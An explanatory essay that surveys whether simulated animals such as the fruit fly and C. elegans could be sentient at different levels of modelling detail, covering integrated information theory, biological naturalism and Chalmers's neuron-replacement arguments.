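# How Detailed a Simulated Animal Must Be Before It Could Be Sentient

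## Levels of detail in simulated animals, and what sentience means

A simulated animal is a computer model of an animal. Ecologists build such models to study how predator and prey populations rise and fall together, animators and roboticists to make bodies move convincingly, and neuroscientists to test theories about nervous systems. The models vary widely in detail. Some represent a whole species with a single number, while others give every nerve cell in a fruit fly its own electrical state. Philosophers, and recently many programmers, ask whether anything in such a model could feel pain or pleasure, and how much of the animal the model would have to include first.

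In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who has a background in computational neuroscience, recalled switching off his office computer one evening, realising that he was deleting a neural network, and wondering whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was crushing by walking across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. Almost all of the dispute is over how complex a network must be, and in which respect.

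### Sentience, valence and nociception

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, Weir divides it into consciousness and valence. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Toothache has negative valence, quenching a thirst has positive valence, and looking at a brick wall may have none. A creature could in principle have consciousness without valence. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whom Weir cites, speculate that animals such as jellyfish might have a meaningless "white-noise sensation", and a creature with only that sensation would be conscious but not sentient.

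Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. A dog, unlike a vase, matters for its own sake and not just because its owner would miss it. In Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, an undated article on virtual research animals, officials of two American animal-protection groups both based an animal's claim to protection on its awareness or its capacity to suffer. Many people would agree, but this is a moral claim, and it doesn't settle the factual question of which things are sentient.

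Nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, is easy to confuse with pain. Laboratory workers judge whether a rat is in pain partly by its face, looking for squinting, flattened cheeks and changes in the ears and whiskers. Weir points out that these movements are reflexes, which the rat's nervous system would produce even if the rat felt nothing. They are good evidence that an animal is in pain if it is capable of feeling pain, but poor evidence that it has this capacity. A programmer can easily give a cartoon rat the same grimace. Weir trusts the real rat's grimace more because a brain similar to ours produces it, which is why the processes inside a simulation matter as well as its behaviour.

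### Simulation, emulation and functionalism

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains into software, distinguish two kinds of copy. A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the inner causal workings that lead to those results, at some chosen level of description. They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and produces outputs O by a rule g:

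x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also equivalent to the first system's rule f under a one-to-one mapping between their states. Read strictly, this definition is too demanding for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial differences then grow until the copy no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser test, in which the model's error stays smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

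*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory itself, or report that there was none.

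An emulation can be inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues measure accuracy separately. A model's *level of detail* is the smallest part of the animal that it represents separately, such as a whole animal, a neuron or an ion channel. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the real animal at that level. An equation that accurately forecasts the size of a fly population has high fidelity at a very coarse level. A model of every neuron in the fly has fine detail, but its fidelity is low if the connection strengths are badly guessed.

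Whether copying the workings of a brain would also copy its feelings depends largely on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads an animal to withdraw, guard the injured part and later avoid what hurt it. If that is right, pain could occur in a computer as well as in nerve tissue, though functionalists disagree about how closely a program must match the animal for this to happen. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept that an emulated mouse behaves exactly like a mouse and still deny that it feels anything.

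### Six levels of detail

The coarsest models are population equations, which track only the number of animals. An agent-based model represents each animal separately as a small set of variables and updates them by rules at every step. The next level of detail is a trained controller, an artificial neural network that learns, by trial and reward or by imitation, to move a simulated body. A physics program calculates the body's weight, joints and collisions.

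The three finer levels start from the nervous system. A connectome is a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them. Modellers can turn it into a working network by making each cell a point neuron, a simplified neuron with no shape that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. More detailed models give each neuron its branching shape and its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. The most detailed models also simulate molecules.

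Sandberg and Bostrom have a longer ladder of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007.

| Level of detail | Smallest parts represented | Nearest level in Sandberg and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Population equations | Totals for each species | None |
| Agent-based model | Whole animals | None, or level 1 (computational modules) if the rules copy an animal's real decision process |
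| Trained controller in a simulated body | Body segments, and the units of an artificial network | Level 3 (averaged activity of groups of neurons), in form only |
| Point neurons wired from a connectome | Single neurons and their connections | Level 4 (spiking neural network) |
| Neurons with shape and ion channels | Small patches of a neuron | Level 5 (electrophysiology) |
| Molecules | Chemical concentrations, then single molecules | Levels 6 to 11 |

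The top level matches the roadmap only loosely, because the roadmap concerns copies of a particular brain. A trained controller may contain thousands of artificial neurons, none of which corresponds to a neuron or group of neurons in any animal.

The roadmap grades success on a separate scale. The lowest criteria are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. A "functional brain emulation" (criterion 3) shows basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. Criterion 4 requires the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and criterion 5 requires reproducing a particular individual well enough that people who knew the animal could recognise it. "Mind emulation", which requires subjective experience of the same kind as the original's, is criterion 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom include it for completeness, call it poorly understood and hard to test,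 and set it aside. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report. Both documents describe in detail how one might copy an animal's brain, but neither addresses whether the copy would feel anything.

A useful idea here is scale separation, which means that large-scale events follow their own rules and can be predicted without tracking the small parts. An emulator of an old computer, for example, reproduces its memory and processor while ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones. Whole brain emulation assumes that brains have scale separation at some level between atoms and the whole organ. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might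 need levels 8 or 9. The poll was about emulating a brain, not about sentience. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details are necessary as an unresolved question.

### One wound at each level

Suppose a spider bites a fruit fly on the leg, and the fly gets away.

Population equations have no place for this. In the classic predator–prey model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s, the number of prey N changes as

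dN/dt = rN − aNP

where P is the number of predators, r is the rate at which prey multiply and a sets how often a meeting ends in a kill. A fly that escapes with a bitten leg alters neither N nor P. A modeller could add a third total for injured flies, and the bite would then move one unit from one total to another, but there would still be no individual fly for it to happen to.

An agent-based model represents each animal as an individual, but in little detail. A fly might consist of a position, a direction of travel and an energy score. A bite might lower the score from 10 to 7, and a rule might make any fly with a score below 8 move slowly and keep away from spiders. The score then represents damage because the rule uses it. Without the rule, the score would not affect the fly or represent damage, whatever label the programmer gave it.

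When a trained network controls the simulated animal, the wound can show up in several places. The physics program registers the spider's jaws as a force on the leg, but the usual rigid leg does not tear, so a designer who wants an injury has to add one, for example by weakening a joint. The leg then lags, which changes the network's readings from its joints and so the activity of its units. During training the designer may also subtract points for every bite, which alters the network's connections until it tends to avoid spiders. Once training ends, those connections normally stay fixed and bites carry no penalty. Nobody designed the units to encode "injured leg", so an experimenter would have to examine them to find out whether they do.

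A point neuron has a voltage V that leaks back towards its resting value V₀ and rises or falls with its input I:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal to the cells it connects to, and resets. The constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers must guess, borrow or fit these values. The connectome also doesn't include the fly's legs, so to simulate a wound to one, someone has to decide which sensory neurons would respond to a bite and make them fire. The signal then spreads along wiring copied from a real fly.

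A hobby project of September 2026 shows how much that choice matters. Alex Wormuth connected a simulated fly nervous system to the video game *Doom*. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain, So Engineers Taught It To Play Doom* (Leong, 2026) reports that when the player's character takes damage, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing neurons, known as PPL101. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, the pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in a part of the brain that real flies use to form conditioned reflexes. Wormuth warned that there was no proof that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. The model also receives every frame of the game as signals to its light-sensing cells, but damage to the character counts as a punishment only because Wormuth wired it to the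 two dopamine neurons.

A model that includes each neuron's shape and ion channels can simulate how a signal starts and how the cell changes afterwards. Pressure on a nerve ending opens some of its channels, ions flow in, and the voltage change travels along the branch. The model tracks the voltage in each patch of the cell, the share of each kind of channel that is open, and the concentrations of ions. If it also lets the channels' properties change, the ending can become more sensitive afterwards, which is the cellular side of soreness. A standard point neuron has a fixed threshold, so it does not become more sensitive unless someone adds that feature.

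In a simulation at the level of molecules, the bite could be a wound in the ordinary sense. Membranes rupture, the contents of broken cells leak out, and some of them bind to receptors on nearby nerve endings. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags on proteins) among the quantities that characterise the state of a brain's network. An injury could disturb all of these, so the simulation would not need a separate variable for damage. The computing power required rises steeply at finer levels of detail, though, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that the lowest level, quantum interactions, may be fundamentally out of reach.

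Even this holds only if the simulated region includes the leg. Even if it were correct to the last molecule, a model of the fly's brain alone would contain only incoming signals and no wound, while the crude agent with its energy score does register an injury to its "body". How well a model represents damage therefore depends not only on its level of detail, but also on how much of the body it includes and whether anything in it responds to the damage.

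### Two small animals and very large numbers

The most advanced neuron-level simulations are of two small animals, a roundworm and the fruit fly. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and the volunteers of the OpenWorm project set out to simulate the whole animal in software. The fruit fly has about 550 times as many neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps 166,691 neurons in one male's brain and ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, counting the fibres that come in from its sense organs. Other published counts of around 140,000 neurons cover only the brain.

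The question matters mainly because software is easy to copy, so a mistake about whether one simulated animal is sentient would apply to every copy. Harvard Political Review noted that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals where they now use dozens of real ones, so if virtual animals can suffer, the sufferers could soon outnumber the living animals they replace. Google and its partners announced the finished male fly map on 3 September 2026, and by 26 September Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, could point to hundreds of demonstrations containing simulated flies, including one on the user's desktop. A Polish news report, GeekWeek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty*, gave a figure of more than ten thousand downloads a day for FlyWire Codex, a collection of fly data. One simulated fly, built for the game *Minecraft*,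 runs in real time on a computer with eight processor cores. Webb thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient but still felt uneasy, while Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

### Four answers

Some hold that no digital simulation can be sentient at any level of detail. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad told Harvard Political Review that a real waterfall is wet and a simulated one is "just squiggles". Others hold that an accurate copy of an animal's neurons and their interactions would feel what the animal feels, and the bioethics site BioEdge quotes Sandberg's advice to treat any emulation as if this were so. A third group thinks sentience depends on functional architecture, the arrangement of large-scale processes such as perception, memory and the sharing of information between them, which a program might have without copying any neurons. Some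 also suspect that even very simple agents may count a little. The neuroscientist Jeffrey Lichtman surprised himself by telling Harvard Political Review that an equation that behaves as if it feels pain "in some sense feels pain".

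## The view that no digital simulation can be sentient

Some people think no amount of detail could make a simulated animal sentient, because running a program is the wrong kind of process. On this view, adding neurons, ion channels or molecules to a simulated worm brings it no closer to feeling anything. Its supporters disagree about what the right kind of process is. Some think sentience needs a living body, while others think it needs a particular pattern of physical cause and effect, which a suitable machine could have.

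### Simulated storms

Harnad's remark about the waterfall resembles an argument that the philosopher John Searle made famous in 1980. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and Searle asked why anyone should expect a simulated mind to be different. He argued that a program moves symbols around by formal rules, and that the symbols stand for rain or pain only because people interpret them that way. In his view, a brain produces a mind through its causal powers, meaning what its physical parts do to one another. Searle allowed that a machine might have equivalent powers, but he denied that it could get them just by running the right program.

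What a simulation represents can depend on how someone interprets its numbers, as a simple model of a forest fire shows. Each square of a grid holds a 0, 1 or 2. At each step, a 1 next to a 2 becomes a 2, and a 2 becomes a 0. If 1 means a healthy tree and 2 a burning one, the model shows a fire spreading across the grid. The same numbers describe an epidemic if 1 means a healthy person and 2 an infected one. Brinz (2026) reports in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that the philosopher Claus Beisbart concludes from this that the calculations alone can't settle which objects a simulation contains. Likewise, the bitten fly's energy score could equally represent the battery charge of a robot vacuum cleaner.

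Simulating some things does produce the real thing, which is the weak point of the storm argument. A simulated calculator really adds, and a computer really plays chess. According to the neuroscientist Anil Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for it. Computation is sufficient for adding but not for storms or digestion, which need water and food. People disagree about whether it is sufficient for sentience, so the storm argument can't settle the matter. A common retort is that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated animal caught in it. As Seth points out, this also assumes an answer to the disputed question, because it assumes that the simulated animal can feel.

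### Living bodies

Seth argues that sentience is more like digestion than like adding. He defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them, so being alive doesn't show that a real worm feels anything. He doesn't insist on carbon chemistry. He concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current computers but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

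He argues, in part, that nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, as well as to send signals. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes straight through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an impractically large number of points.

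Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes about animal minds, uses facts about living neurons to argue against the thought experiment in which someone replaces a person's neurons with chips one at a time. Living neurons have to fuel themselves, and their precise timing matters. They also produce electric fields. When many neurons are active in rhythm, these fields add up across the tissue and can influence when other cells fire, including cells they aren't connected to. He argues that a brain with non-living parts would inevitably work differently inside and so behave differently too.

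If electric fields and drifting nitric oxide affect how brains work, that is a reason to add detail to a simulation. A connectome doesn't record either, but a modeller with enough computing power could include both. They count against simulation as such only if the physical activity itself matters. A computer might hold accurate numbers for the electric field in a fly's brain while the field around the computer's own circuits was very different. Godfrey-Smith has also suggested that consciousness requires a subject and that only an embodied organism can be one. Adding detail to a program wouldn't make it an embodied organism.

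Seth has a more direct argument about valence. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting its wrong guesses. Guesses about the outside world mostly serve to find out what is there, while guesses about the body mostly serve to control it, for instance by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth links these bodily guesses to emotional experiences, which feel good or bad. He then traces the body's self-maintenance down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own material and boundaries, as a computer does not. If a simulated fly's energy score falls to zero, the program may delete the fly, but this doesn't endanger the memory chip.

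This would explain why animals have pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but it doesn't follow that only something keeping itself alive could have them. Seth accepts that his arguments don't rule out consciousness in silicon. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (September 2026) gives the functionalist reply that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still do a similar job, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary for consciousness.

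### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi reached a similar conclusion about ordinary computers without claiming that consciousness requires life. His integrated information theory (IIT) makes consciousness depend on properties that *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls "neither computational nor distinctively biological". In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues start with five properties that they think every experience has, and turn each into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

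| Property of every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| It exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality) | Its parts must affect one another, not only things outside |
| It is this experience and no other (information) | Its present state must pick out a specific cause and effect |
| It is a single whole (integration) | Cutting it into separate parts must lose something |
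| It has borders (exclusion) | Only the set of parts that is hardest to divide counts |
| It has an inner structure (composition) | Groups of parts must have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

To apply the theory, an investigator lists the system's parts, sets them to every possible combination of states and records what follows each one. Four on–off parts have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The investigator then cuts the connections between one group of parts and the rest, and calculates how much less the system's state determines about its past and future after the cut. The smallest loss from any such cut is the system's integrated information, written φ (phi). If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting either connection loses something, so φ is above zero. If B copies A but A does not depend on B, cutting the path from B to A loses nothing, so φ is zero.

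The investigator repeats this for every set of parts, at finer and coarser scales, and keeps the set with the highest φ, which Tononi calls a complex. The causes and effects of the groups within the complex also have φ values, which add up to Φ (capital phi), the amount of consciousness. The way these causes and effects overlap is supposed to determine what the experience is like.

The parts in this procedure are physical things that someone could observe and change. A simulated neuron is a pattern of charges in a computer's memory, not one of these parts. When it "excites" another simulated neuron, the processor fetches some numbers, adds them and stores the result somewhere else, so the two patterns never act on each other directly. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch adapt Searle's storm example to make this point, noting that a computer that simulates a giant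 star doesn't bend space-time around itself.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) calculated φ for a network of four logic gates, PQRS, and for a basic 117-gate computer programmed to do everything PQRS does. The four gates formed one complex, with φ above zero and many overlapping causes and effects. The computer as a whole had a φ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, had φ above zero, but their inner structure was trivial and stayed the same whichever network the computer was simulating.

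Findlay and colleagues also argue that the result holds whatever the simulated network does, and that a computer might even simulate every neuron in a human brain without having the person's experience. That is an extrapolation, since nobody can do the full calculation for a modern processor. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues that the result should be the same because each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny fraction of the others, whatever program is running.

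*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives an example that poses an even greater problem for anyone who hopes to copy an animal. It describes three circuits that count coins. Each has three on–off units, giving it eight possible states, and advances one state per coin. Their outputs are identical and their states match one to one, but their units are connected differently. Each circuit emulates the other two under Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition. According to IIT, they still differ in their inner cause and effect, and so in any experience they have.

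### A perfect worm on two kinds of chip

If integrated information theory (IIT) is right, even a perfect simulation of *C. elegans* on an ordinary chip, accurate down to the last ion channel, would lack the worm's experiences, if the worm has any. The chip's registers and clock might have tiny amounts of experience, but these would be the same if the chip were running a spreadsheet, and they wouldn't become painful when the simulated worm touched something harmful.

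IIT treats brain-like hardware differently from digital simulations. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports Tononi and Koch's claim that an electronic device with connections and dynamics similar to a brain's would be conscious. A chip with 302 physical units that act on one another just as the worm's neurons do should therefore have whatever experience the worm has. Chips that engineers call "neuromorphic", or brain-inspired, don't necessarily qualify, because some are standard digital hardware optimised for parallel work.

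Nobody can say how much experience that would be. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains that exact calculations are feasible only for very small networks, because the number of states and ways to divide the network grows exponentially. Even if each of the worm's neurons were simply on or off, it would have 2³⁰² combined states, a number with 91 digits. Under IIT, the number of neurons is not enough for an estimate either. The human cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but proponents think it contributes nothing to experience because its signals run mostly one way through separate modules.

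In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Aaronson objects that IIT implies that a simple two-dimensional grid of connected elements is conscious, but that a single line of them is not. Tononi accepts this. Few other people would, and this implication is a good reason to be wary of using IIT to decide which simulated animals can suffer. The objection doesn't affect Searle's and Seth's arguments against digital sentience, which don't rely on Φ.

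### What it would take to duplicate a brain

If a simulation isn't enough, an engineer would have to build what Brinz calls a duplicate, which Brinz defines using scientific models. A model consists of some mathematics, a statement of which measurable properties the variables represent, and a statement of which physical processes change those properties. A duplicate must match the mathematics, as a simulation does, but must also have those properties and change through those processes.

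He again uses the example of a forest fire. Nothing burns in a laptop running a model of the fire. Students could instead follow the model's rules by hand, lighting and removing candles on a chessboard. The candles burn, but the students' decisions spread the fire, so this is still a simulation. If the students stand matches close enough together to light each other, heat spreads the fire and the board duplicates a forest fire.

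Brinz then takes a 2008 model of part of the mammalian brain, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, and derives six conditions for duplicating it:

1. It has vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons, and others with the properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts fire in spikes.
3. The movement of ions drives the activity.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
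5. These parts change in strength over both short and long periods.
6. Everything has the right connections.

Existing devices appear to meet each of these conditions except perhaps the last, though different devices meet different conditions. Wormuth's *Doom*-playing fly meets none of conditions 1 to 5, because its neurons and dopamine exist only as numbers.

Even if only the brain's computations matter and its chemicals are incidental, ordinary digital chips also fail Brinz's looser conditions for duplicating a computation. When a simulated neuron's activity doubles, the pattern of charge changes across the capacitors that store the number, typically 32 of them, but no voltage in the computer doubles. The capacitors for two connected neurons also have no more contact with each other than those for two unconnected ones. Analog chips do better if they use memristors, components whose resistance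 depends on the current that has passed through them, because the resistance can represent the strength of a synapse and change in proportion to it.

On Brinz's account, one thing duplicates another only relative to a model, so the account doesn't identify which properties sentience needs. A metal artificial heart duplicates the pumping of a real one, while a heart printed from human tissue duplicates its anatomy but can't pump. To build a duplicate worm that could feel, an engineer would first have to know which model of the worm captures feeling, and whether that model includes ions or only the connections between neurons. So the question of how much detail is needed, which this view dismisses for software, still applies to hardware.

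### The unfolding argument

IIT also makes it difficult to use behaviour as evidence of consciousness. In a recurrent network, signals can loop back to the units that sent them. In a feed-forward network they only travel onwards, so φ is zero and, according to IIT, the network can't be conscious. But an engineer can in principle turn any recurrent network into a feed-forward one with the same behaviour. If a unit's next state depends on what happened three steps ago, the engineer replaces the loop with a chain of three units that passes the old state along, one unit per step. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of IIT, includes two networks that behave identically for at least four time steps, across 6,561 input states, though only one would be conscious according to the theory.

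Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this to argue against the theory in 2019. Researchers learn what people experience from their words and actions. An unfolded brain would produce the same words and actions as the original, so no experiment of this kind could show that the loops matter. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument a year later. In their version, if an unconscious mechanism could replace the one in a conscious system without changing any outward response, then the data could be explained without the original mechanism.

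One practical response is that nobody can unfold a living person's brain, and that the chains grow longer the further back its memory reaches. This isn't a complete answer, because unfolding doesn't always need extra parts. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two controllers for an electronic tollbooth, one with feedback and one without, that behave identically and use three bits each.

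Albantakis, who helped to develop IIT, has a better reply. She argues that people's reports count as evidence because healthy adults can check them against their own experience, and that nothing would validate the unfolded brain's reports in this way. She proposes testing IIT on people and then applying it to other systems. IIT implies, for example, that neurons which stay silent but could have fired may contribute to an experience, and researchers are now testing this. Success with people would count in IIT's favour, but it wouldn't directly test the claim about computers, because none of the subjects would be a computer simulation.

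The unfolding argument is also a poor defence of the claim that simulated worms could be sentient. If only outward responses count as evidence, nobody has grounds to think an emulated worm more likely to be sentient than any other program with the same outputs, even a giant table listing a response to every input. Most people who expect a neuron-by-neuron copy to be sentient wouldn't say the same of a table. Seth can also answer the argument by doubting that a non-living replacement could behave in exactly the same way.

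### Could any evidence decide it?

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that both sides claim to know too much. He says that verdicts about machine consciousness should rest on scientific evidence, and that all the evidence so far comes from living organisms. Suppose experiments show that people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it widely, as global workspace theory predicts. The broadcasting might be enough by itself, or only in a living brain. Every subject in the experiments has a living brain, so the results fit both possibilities equally well. McClelland calls this limit an "epistemic wall".

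His argument implies that reason to believe a worm or a fruit fly larva is conscious would not, by itself, be reason to believe that an emulation is. Scientists can extend findings about people to other animals with some caution, but in his view this evidence has no bearing on whether a program is conscious, which is different from saying that the evidence is evenly balanced. However, he separates consciousness from sentience, which he considers more important morally, and argues that people can learn enough about artificial sentience to guide their decisions without settling whether machines are conscious.

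According to McClelland, settling the question would take a deep explanation of consciousness, one that shows why a given process comes with experience. An investigator could then check whether a simulated worm met the conditions for experience. No current theory offers such an explanation, and he doubts that one will arrive soon.

Lesser findings could still weaken particular arguments. Seth describes new ways to measure scale separation, which whole brain emulation assumes that brains have. Engineers design computers to have it, but brains were under no evolutionary pressure to have it. If a worm's nervous system turned out to have it at the level of whole neurons, the argument that chemistry and behaviour are inseparable would be much weaker, at least for worms. The finding would not weaken the view that the living process itself matters.

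## The view that copying the neurons is enough

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently accurate copy of an animal's neurons and their interactions would feel whatever the animal feels. On this view, if *C. elegans* can suffer, so could a good enough emulation of its 302 neurons. McClelland's point about evidence applies here too, since every confirmed case of consciousness involves living tissue. Defenders of the view therefore rely mainly on a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a brain piece by piece.

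### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known version of this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if their functional organisation is the same at a fine enough level of detail. A functional organisation consists of a set of components, the possible states of each, and the rules that determine each component's next state from the earlier states of all the components and from outside inputs. The components can be made of any material, even water pipes, as long as they follow these rules.

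Chalmers begins his argument by supposing that this is false, and that a silicon copy of his brain, which he calls Robot, has the same organisation but feels nothing.

1. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips now communicate digitally. This continues until no neurons remain and the patient is a copy of Robot.
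3. Every patient along the way behaves just as Chalmers would, because the organisation never changes.
4. Since the first patient has vivid experiences and the last has none, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
5. If it stops suddenly, one chip makes the difference between a full field of experience and nothing. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, a patient in the middle, Joe, sees faint pink while insisting that he sees bright red, and complains of a throbbing headache when he has only a twinge. Joe is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about almost everything he experiences.
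7. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers offers the gradual-replacement argument as a plausibility argument, not a proof. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) disputes a weaker version, which it presents as an induction: replacing one neuron with a chip makes no difference, so neither does replacing the next, and so on to the last. Similar reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chalmers allows that experience could fade by small steps. He objects only that this would produce patients who are badly mistaken about their own experience, which he finds implausible.

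Searle was willing to accept that experience could fade. He imagined a patient who is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before the operation, so nothing in his head could amount to the panic. This reply seems right, but it doesn't address the case of Joe, who is wrong about his own experience and never panics.

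The philosopher Ned Block doubts that Joe is as healthy as Chalmers claims. Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) reports that Block thinks the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are malfunctioning badly, and that calling them healthy because their organisation is unchanged assumes the conclusion. Some real people make a similar mistake about their experience. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't, so the dispute again depends on what counts as impaired.

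Mogensen gives a different reply, comparing the surgery to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether there is still a bronze statue, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, if experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and only brain activity counts, then halfway through the surgery it becomes unclear whether the patient has a brain, and so whether he has any experience. But there is never a patient who definitely has faded experiences and is mistaken about them.

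This reply works only if experience belongs to the pattern as a whole. Otherwise the surgeon could replace just the neurons that handle vision, and leave someone who was definitely conscious, definitely without visual experience, and unaware of the loss. The reply also requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers finds hard to accept. Mogensen thinks they are likely, because evolution led so gradually from single cells to people. His reply shows that someone can reject Chalmers's conclusion without accepting that a person like Joe is possible, but it gives no reason to think that silicon can't feel.

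### Dancing qualia

Robot might be conscious but have different experiences from Chalmers, such as seeing blue where he sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the surgery into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must bring a noticeable change. The surgeon installs the silicon circuit from that stage in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons that do the same job. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour he experiences when he looks at the apple on his desk. But his organisation would stay the same, so he would never notice or remark on the change.

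Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's predicament. He adds that the molecules in anyone's brain change constantly while the neurons go on working as before, so if such details mattered, people's experiences might already be dancing without their knowledge. This point is weaker, because a biological theorist can say that replacing a living part with a similar living part is harmless but replacing it with silicon isn't. Mogensen notes that Chalmers now considers the fading argument better than the dancing one.

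The switch doesn't directly test whether a difference in speed matters, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't simply be plugged into it. Many simulations run slower than the animal. Chalmers would slow down a copy of the brain to match the simulation's speed before comparing them, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to alter experience.

### The same surgery on a worm

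Suppose the surgeon now replaces the neurons of *C. elegans* one at a time, until 302 chips drive the muscles of an otherwise living worm. At every stage the worm backs away when something touches its nose. Suppose also that the original worm finds the touch unpleasant and the worm with 302 chips feels nothing.

A sudden loss of sentience would still be strange in a worm, though less so than in a person. One neuron is about 300 million times as large a share of a worm's nervous system as of a human brain, so the surgeon would have to replace parts of neurons to make the steps comparably small.

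The argument runs into trouble with gradual loss. The worm with 150 chips would find the touch only slightly unpleasant but back away as briskly as ever. It would not be mistaken about its experience, because a worm presumably has no beliefs about how unpleasant things are. Chalmers found Joe's case incredible because Joe's judgments about his experiences didn't match them, and he limits the claim to beings conceptually sophisticated enough to make such judgments. The dancing qualia argument has the same problem. The surgeon could fit a switch to 30 of the worm's neurons and make its discomfort come and go, but nobody would expect the worm to notice.

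The argument therefore applies to worms only by extension from people. If organisation alone determines what a human feels, it would be odd if the same were not true of worms. That extension is reasonable, but it is an additional step, and every doubt about the human case also applies to the conclusion about worms.

A defender could also appeal to the function of discomfort. If the worm's discomfort can fade without changing its behaviour, it is hard to see how discomfort helped its ancestors avoid harm, or why harmful things should feel bad rather than good. William James argued along these lines in 1890. The biological theorist's best answer is that discomfort guides behaviour in living neurons and that something else has the same effect in the chips.

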